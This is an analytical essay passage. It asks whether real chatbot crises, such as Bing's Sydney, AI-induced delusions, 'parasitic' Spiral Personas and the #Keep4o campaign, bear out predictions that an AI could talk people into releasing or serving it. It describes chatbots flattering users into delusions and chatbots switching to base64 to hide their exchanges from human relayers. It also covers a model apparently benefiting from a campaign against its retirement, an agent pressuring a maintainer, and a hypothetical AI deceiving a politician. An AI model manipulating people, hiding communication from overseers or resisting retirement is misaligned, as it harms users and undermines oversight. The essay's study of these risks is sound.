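In February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He described it in an article that The Irish Times republished as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It spent much of the second hour insisting that he didn't love his wife, though Roose kept telling it that it was wrong. He had trouble sleeping afterwards, and he wrote that he now worried such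 systems would learn to persuade people to do destructive things.

This episode looks most like the scene Yudkowsky imagined, in which a system pushes a wary person, in one sitting, toward something he doesn't want. The chatbot failed, though one failure by an erratic early system is weak evidence. It failed because what it said didn't fit Roose's marriage. It told him that his Valentine's Day dinner with his wife had been boring, when they had just enjoyed it. A man whose marriage was in trouble might have found the same messages perceptive.

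In early 2023, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that its chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, partly because it tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages. Roose had asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of themselves that people hide. Microsoft's crude remedy was to limit sessions to five questions (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*). Two years later, people in the crisis cases were exchanging thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

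The third account appeared a month before Roose's on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. The writer was a software engineer who had studied AI safety and considered advanced AI the greatest threat to humanity. He had a chatbot play a girlfriend who was a human-level AI, and over several days he fell in love with the character. It asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment. He started planning to build it a better memory, and later wrote that he might have been helpless to resist letting it out if it had really been so advanced. The account drew new attention when *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, returned to it after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked extensively to a Character.AI chatbot.

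His infatuation ended when he restarted the conversation and the character began describing how it manipulated people. This was the closest thing to a box game with a real AI, and the chatbot nearly won. But the writer had supplied the premise by telling the chatbot that it was an advanced AI, and language models are trained on plenty of fiction in which such an AI asks for its freedom.

### The predictions scored against the cases

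| | Ability of the system | Its goal | The person's resistance | Time needed | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Very low | None | None | Minutes | Confides in it |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Far above human | To get out | Determined | About two hours | Releases it |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superhuman | To take control | Humans want to keep control | Not stated | Helps it escape |
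| Altman, 2023 | Superhuman at persuasion, not in general | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Something "strange" |
| Crisis cases | Fluent, often wrong | Usually none | Little at first, sometimes doubts later | Usually weeks or months | Loses savings, stops medication, harms self or others |

Weizenbaum was the most accurate, roughly right about ability, goal and resistance. He was wrong about the time, and his examples didn't involve anyone doing anything drastic. He may have done better because he was watching people use a real program, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom were reasoning about what a hypothetical machine could do. Altman was partly right about ability, but his post doesn't address most of the other points.

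Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's predictions did poorly in every column but the last, where they were half right. People do act on a chatbot's behalf, as Lemoine did when he found the lawyer and as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did when he drove to the airport to free his "AI wife". But most of the people in the crisis cases were pursuing their own projects, and they mainly hurt themselves and their families.

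The time column matters more than it may seem to. Tom Millar, who thought he had unified physics, talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, eight times the two-hour minimum for one of Yudkowsky's games. It was natural to imagine the box argument as a single conversation, because a boxed AI may get only one chance with its guard, but people can return to a chatbot every evening.

The predictors also missed that a chatbot could influence people by agreeing with them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom pictured an AI that had a goal and talked people into serving it. None of the predictions in the table included companies training chatbots partly on users' approval, or a user talking himself into trouble with a chatbot's encouragement. Sydney argued with Roose and failed to persuade him, while Allan Brooks wrote to government agencies after ChatGPT kept agreeing with him about his supposed mathematical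 discovery.

The earlier predictions also left out how the people who talk to the AI are selected. A company with an AI in a box could pick, screen and replace its gatekeepers. Even if one person in 10,000 would give in, a single gatekeeper chosen at random would almost certainly hold out. Many such people will use a chatbot that is open to the public, and nobody has screened them. The crisis cases are therefore better evidence of danger from chatbots that anyone can use than from an AI talking to a few trained staff.

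The predictors were right that text alone can change some people's lives. Weizenbaum's later worry that understanding the program doesn't protect people also has some support, since Lemoine and the LessWrong writer both knew how language models work. However, their cases became public only because they were affected. Thousands of engineers use chatbots every day without falling in love with one, and in the conspiracy trials frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people. Knowledge may protect people on average but not in every case.

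### Whether the mismatch counts against the predictions

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI far more capable than any human could talk a determined person into releasing it. The crisis cases can neither refute nor confirm this, because none involved such an AI and hardly any involved a person determined to resist. The Gavalas case shows that a chatbot can send a believer on an errand, but the dispute with Yudkowsky was about people who had resolved to say no.

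The cases should change the estimate of how capable a system has to be to move people who aren't resisting. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about systems beyond human ability, but GPT-4o was enough for some users. For wary people the question is still open. The persuasion trials answer it only in part, because changing sides on a policy in an online study has no consequences for the participants, and they hadn't sworn beforehand not to change their minds.

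The prediction is hard to disprove because it is about machines that don't exist yet. People who believe it should say what would count against it. One test would be to repeat the box game with real models. Researchers could recruit ordinary people as gatekeepers, rather than volunteers fascinated by the question, and make them lose a sum they would miss, perhaps a week's pay, if they released the AI. They could then publish the results and, with the players' consent, let independent researchers read the transcripts. The prediction would look stronger if each generation of models won more often, and weaker if much more capable models did no better than their predecessors.

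Some of the games should also last for weeks, as the crises did. Half of the gatekeepers should be free to call a friend before deciding, which Yudkowsky's rules forbade. If those gatekeepers held out much more often than the others, the AI's success would have depended heavily on the gatekeeper being alone.

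## Does unintended influence set a minimum for deliberate manipulation?

If ChatGPT talked Tom Millar into believing that he had unified physics, it did so although nobody at OpenAI wanted him to believe it. That raises the question of what a chatbot could do if it, or its owner, did want something from its users. The lower-bound argument gives a simple answer:

1. Chatbots have drastically changed what some users believe and do, although nobody intended it.
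2. A system that tries to influence people can do anything a system without that aim can do, and can also choose its words for their effect.
3. So a chatbot that tried to influence people could do at least as much as chatbots have already done by accident.

The argument from unintended influence sets a minimum for how much a chatbot can change people, but a manipulator needs them to change in a particular way. The argument is still attractive because it requires no guesses about superhuman machines, only a comparison between an existing chatbot and the same chatbot deliberately used to manipulate people.

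Let $s$ be any way of talking to users, $C(s)$ the number of users whose lives it upends, and $G(s)$ the number it gets to do what a particular manipulator wants. Let $s_0$ be the way chatbots have talked by accident. The best way of talking is at least as good as any other, so

$$\max_s C(s) \ge C(s_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_s G(s) \ge G(s_0).$$

The crisis cases are evidence about $C(s_0)$, but the manipulator's guaranteed minimum is $G(s_0)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously disrupts the lives of 100 users in a million, and two of them happen to do something the manipulator would have wanted. His minimum is then two in a million. If he wants someone to approve a payment, the minimum may be zero.

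The minimum therefore depends on the goal. Someone who only wanted to cause disorder could count all 100. An AI system that aimed to stay switched on would also have a head start, because about half of the Stanford chat logs turned to AI sentience, and people who think a chatbot is alive often want to protect it. The crisis cases set almost no minimum for goals that conversations don't drift towards on their own.

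### What aiming adds and what it costs

The second premise is true of an ideal manipulator, who could always copy the flatterer word for word. But flattery reinforces what users already lean toward believing. ChatGPT kept telling Allan Brooks that his discovery was real because he kept asking. If it had been trying to get his employer's client list, it would have had to change the subject, which might have made him suspicious.

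People are also less tolerant of a chatbot that opposes them. Participants in Rathje's study preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and when the Bing chatbot contradicted Kevin Roose about his marriage, it frightened him without persuading him.

Current models may even manipulate people more easily by accident than on instruction. GPT-5.2, for example, usually did not follow Costello's instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory. A trained model can easily recognise an instruction to mislead someone, but when it slides slowly into agreement over 3,000 messages, each step looks like ordinary conversation.

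By contrast, the persuasion trials show that deliberate persuasion works when the stakes are low, even on people who start out opposed. Nobody has shown that it also works when the person would lose something by going along with it, such as his job.

### Influence shaped by approval

The first premise is also too simple in calling the influence "unintended". OpenAI didn't intend to make anyone delusional, but it did train its models on what people approved of. Similarly, a television writer who keeps whatever raised the ratings each week will get better at keeping viewers up past midnight, even if she never intends to. The crisis cases show what happened after a good deal of optimisation for something close to influence.

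So chatbots may already have some of the ability they would gain from being deliberately aimed at influencing people. It is hard to say how much more they would gain. In the persuasion trials, training to persuade helped a small model a good deal and the leading commercial models very little. But those trials tested single conversations, and a model trained to influence people over months might gain far more.

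The minimum can also fall. GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion in the replayed conversations, so not every chatbot still does by accident what GPT-4o did. However, a manipulator could train a model to flatter people again, and anyone can modify models that their developers have published.

### One person or a million

The crisis cases are the extremes of a vast number of conversations, so they are a poor guide to what a chatbot could do to any particular person. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI seeking power would start with the heads of AI companies, who already expect AI to turn out well and might be easy to convince. The cases are little evidence for this, though it may be true. If one user in 10,000 is highly susceptible, and executives are no more susceptible than anyone else, the chance that a group of 20 executives includes at least one highly susceptible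 person is about 0.2%.

The essay argues more broadly that an AI could work through human proxies. Lenin and Hitler took power by persuading and organising people, so a sufficiently capable AI could help someone else do the same. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, and proposes that an AI would back many proxies and drop those who made no progress. Like a recruiter, the AI would benefit from scale, so a low success rate would be enough and it wouldn't need an irresistible technique.

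Readers of the essay doubted parts of this. One argued that the human mind evolved under strong pressure to be persuasive but not to be good at mathematics, so superhuman persuasion should come much later than superhuman mathematics. Another pointed out that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. Others on LessWrong think that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now. The evolutionary argument is somewhat weaker now that chatbots have beaten champion debaters, though they won by making more claims, which is a different skill from controlling followers as Manson did.

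### What Yudkowsky and Soares conclude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI-box games, and Nate Soares wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They give the lower-bound argument only one sentence in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 page of the book's online supplement, though it might seem to suit their case. They say that the cases of people with no history of mental illness provide "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. Even this may overstate the evidence, because having no history of mental illness is only a weak sign that someone was healthy.

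Their main point is about control. ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to tell someone on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius, but it has told such people that they are. They compare it to a man called John, who agrees that flattering his pre-psychotic friends would harm them and then does it anyway. They argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if all the friends he harmed were unusually vulnerable. Their argument therefore holds even if the people harmed by chatbots were unusually vulnerable, though that explanation would mostly defeat the argument that unintended influence sets a minimum for deliberate manipulation.

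The comparison with John is the argument's weak point because he knows what he is doing, while a model that answers an abstract question correctly might still fail to notice that its user is becoming ill. Researchers could test this by stopping the model in the middle of a delusional spiral and asking whether the user seems delusional. If it said yes and then kept flattering him, the comparison would be fair. One replayed conversation in DelusionEval offers some support for the comparison, since Qwen's reply left out the caution in its reasoning.

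Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the models don't seem strategic about this. ChatGPT has not, for example, persuaded a deluded hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. They think the behaviour occurs because training doesn't give a model the goals its developers wanted, and they expected companies to eventually suppress it without removing that cause. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 fits that prediction, but it fits equally well with the problem having been solved.

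### "Parasitic AI"

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes the closest thing to large numbers of people working for a chatbot, based on Lopez's reading of at least hundreds of Reddit accounts. Typically, a person announced in the spring of 2025 that their AI had "awakened" and began posting long texts the chatbot had written about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Lopez calls these AI characters "Spiral Personas".

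Many users then took on projects. Some posted "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a newer ChatGPT model, and they worked about half the time. Others saved their chatbot's character in files called "spores", set up forums, campaigned for AI rights, or copied messages between two chatbots so they could talk to each other. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a way of encoding text that people can't read at a glance, so the users copying the messages probably no longer knew what the messages said.

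Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in total. She found that the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism, though users came from all kinds of backgrounds. Most had not lost touch with reality. GPT-4o had started nearly all the cases, and the activity declined when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025.

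She thinks the most likely explanation is that the behaviour was mostly "emergently parasitic", although the word "parasitic" suggests a creature pursuing its own interests. If a chatbot encourages its user to post its words, they will be posted more often and other people will copy them, without anyone having to plan it. One reader compared it to a chain letter, which spreads because it contains an instruction to copy it, whatever its author intended.

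Other replies disputed that the relationship was parasitic. One reader thought the users might be misguided altruists who believed they were giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. Lopez answered that a parasite can have a willing host, and that many users seemed to act from an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader said the impetus came from the users, and the chatbot only reflected their half-formed ideas back to them. A third asked to see whole conversations, because excerpts don't show how much prompting came before them. The missing logs are the most serious gap in the evidence, because without them nobody can tell whether the user or the chatbot first proposed the seeds, the forum or the campaign.

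Lopez has some evidence that the chatbots set the direction. People with very different interests ended up writing about the same themes, and some were upset to find their private insights on other people's pages. But they were also reading one another's posts and pasting in one another's seeds, which would lead them to similar themes whatever the chatbots did.

Raymond Douglas extended the biological analogy in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the pattern of text is what spreads, and the character in the conversation is more like a symptom. A kind, sincere-sounding character could therefore belong to a pattern that does its users a lot of harm. He predicts that patterns which spread by getting people to post online will be more harmful than ones that live in a long private relationship, because a pattern that needs only one post doesn't depend on the person afterwards. He also expected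 distinct variants to appear, and wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. That prediction can now be checked.

Selection of this kind makes it harder to separate accidental from deliberate influence, as the lower-bound argument does, because it can produce behaviour that looks purposeful when there is no purpose. It is also the best evidence that $G(s_0)$ can be above zero. Thousands of people may have done small jobs that a chatbot suggested to help spread its words. But posting on Reddit is easy, public and legal, and these users believed in the cause. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* proposes extending the term to any system that uses people as mere means to a machine's goals, which would cover the recruitment model. None of Lopez's cases clearly shows a system that had such a goal before it interacted with the user.

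### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August 2025, users who loved the old model protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave in within days, restoring GPT-4o to subscribers on two paid plans on 9 August, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. Someone looking for signs of AI resisting shutdown could find these events very suggestive.

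Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, found similar attachment in 150 Japanese and English posts, in which people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend.

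Many of the demands, however, came from annoyed customers. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely than others to use the language of users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Rights language appeared in 51.6% of posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. These users argued for their own right to pick a model, whereas people recruited by a chatbot would presumably argue for the chatbot's interests.

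People have also protested the loss of companions and services that hadn't urged them to. Lai describes Replika users grieving in 2023 after the company removed the companion app's erotic role-play, and Reddit users organising blackouts over the site's policies. So "merely attached" better describes most #Keep4o campaigners. However, the 1,482 posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and her study didn't examine what GPT-4o had told those people.

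GPT-4o may well have helped the campaign to save it. A sycophantic chatbot would support a user who said he wanted to do so, and might draft his post and suggest whom to send it to. That would amplify a wish he already had. Evidence of recruitment would be GPT-4o raising the campaign with many users who had not thought of joining one and had no contact with one another. Campaigners could settle much of this question by sharing their chat logs from the days before their first post.

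The campaign had limited success, keeping GPT-4o available for about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of daily users still chose it (PiunikaWeb, 2026). That figure understates the model's popularity, because it is a percentage of all users and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only to paying ones. If ChatGPT had 200 million daily users, 0.1% would be 200,000 people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and in May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking for the model back. By then it claimed over a million posts, a number nobody has verified.

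Lopez worries that future models will learn from accounts of the campaign that such a tactic works. A company might also keep its best-loved models longer than the others, which would favor models that inspire attachment even if no person or model intended it. GPT-4o's retirement shows that a company's other interests can outweigh this pressure.

### The steps a recruiter would need

A recruiter has to find someone, win his trust, give him a goal, get him to act on it, keep him quiet, and rely on him to do the job properly. The crisis cases provide much more evidence about some of these steps than others.

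| Step | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a susceptible person | A model trained on ratings learned which users were gullible | The users were simulated |
| Win more trust than family or friends | Stein-Erik Soelberg and others | Some were already ill |
| Supply a goal | Chatbots argued people into conspiracy theories | The participants already half believed them |
| Get a costly action | Jonathan Gavalas's alleged drive to the airport | Nobody had chosen the goal |
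| Keep it secret | Sophie Rottenberg hid her distress for months | She probably had her own reasons |
| Get a useful task done | Lopez's users posted seeds and ran forums | The tasks were easy and public |

Deliberate manipulation can fail at one step even if the others succeed. Suppose that 100 users in a million come to trust a chatbot completely, one in five of those would accept a goal it supplied, one in five of those would act on it at a real sacrifice, and half of those would keep quiet. That leaves two people per million, or 2,000 among a billion users. If nobody would accept a goal that went against their own interests, the number is zero however many people trust the chatbot. The crisis cases provide the most evidence about trust and the least about whether users would accept a goal the chatbot supplied.

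The people most attached to chatbots may also not be the ones a manipulative AI would need. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI that got a handful of skilled young professionals, such as engineers and security experts, to help it. He noted that the people he had seen declare their love for a chatbot were mostly older, and about four-fifths of them were women. This is one person's impression, but a survey could easily test it, and who the attached users are matters more to a recruiter than how many there are.

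In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had pressured the maintainer of a real software project, who refused to comply. One refusal is little evidence of how often such pressure succeeds. But the maintainer checked what a stranger told him before acting on it, which the people in the crisis cases had mostly stopped doing.

### An adviser who is usually right

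Manipulation may not require a crisis. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical in which an AI system tries to make a busy politician distrust a longtime aide. The AI has been right many times, including about an infrastructure bill, where ignoring its warnings led to $40 million in emergency repairs. Over a month, it mentions the aide's absences, passes on a critical report and shows the politician only the weakest arguments in the aide's defence. Much of the corroboration comes from other people who use the same AI. Because the lie looks like the AI's other advice, he has no reason to single it out.

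Here the AI gains influence by being useful and accurate, whereas flattery drove the spirals in the crisis cases. Eliminating sycophancy in chatbots would not prevent this kind of influence, and might make it easier by making them more trustworthy. According to the essay, such an AI could probably convince people of something slightly crazy, but probably not that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario assumes an AI that outperforms people at all remote work and is already trying to deceive them.

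Politicians already depend on human experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field and have politics of their own, and these experts have a good deal of influence without controlling anyone. An AI might gain more influence than they do because it could advise the politician, his staff and his critics at once, and summarise most of what each of them read. The essay therefore recommends preventing copies of an AI from sharing a large common memory, and having rival systems check one another's claims. Such checks would help only if the rivals had both a reason to expose a lie and access to the evidence.

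Ordinary fraud gives another minimum for deliberate manipulation, and in one respect a better one, because somebody chose the goal in advance. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026) lists AI psychosis among the reasons to work on protecting people's judgement, alongside a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Scammers used faked video of its chief financial officer and other staff on a call, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. The employee didn't need to be lonely, ill or in love with a machine, only mistaken about who was asking. But people planned the fraud and AI supplied the faces, so the case sets a minimum for criminals with AI tools, not for an AI system acting alone, which would also have to do the planning.

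### How developers treat manipulation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards it promises if a model reaches a given level. Persuasion was one of the original categories, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it, higher than for any other category. In April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

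Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its equivalent document, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The framework's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

Neither policy fits the crisis cases well. Rules against political campaigning don't cover a man who believes his chatbot is his wife. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse, and nobody misused Gemini to send Gavalas to the airport. Policies aimed at deliberate misuse can be sensible and still miss this kind of harm, so developers have to look for it in ordinary use.

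Recruitment is hard to test for different reasons. Tests of average effects would barely detect it, and researchers can't ethically try it on the most susceptible people. But a company could search existing conversations for requests that its model keeps making of users who never raised the subject, much as Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for signs of distorted beliefs. If a chatbot were asking thousands of unconnected people for the same favour, that would be far stronger evidence of recruitment than another crisis case would be.
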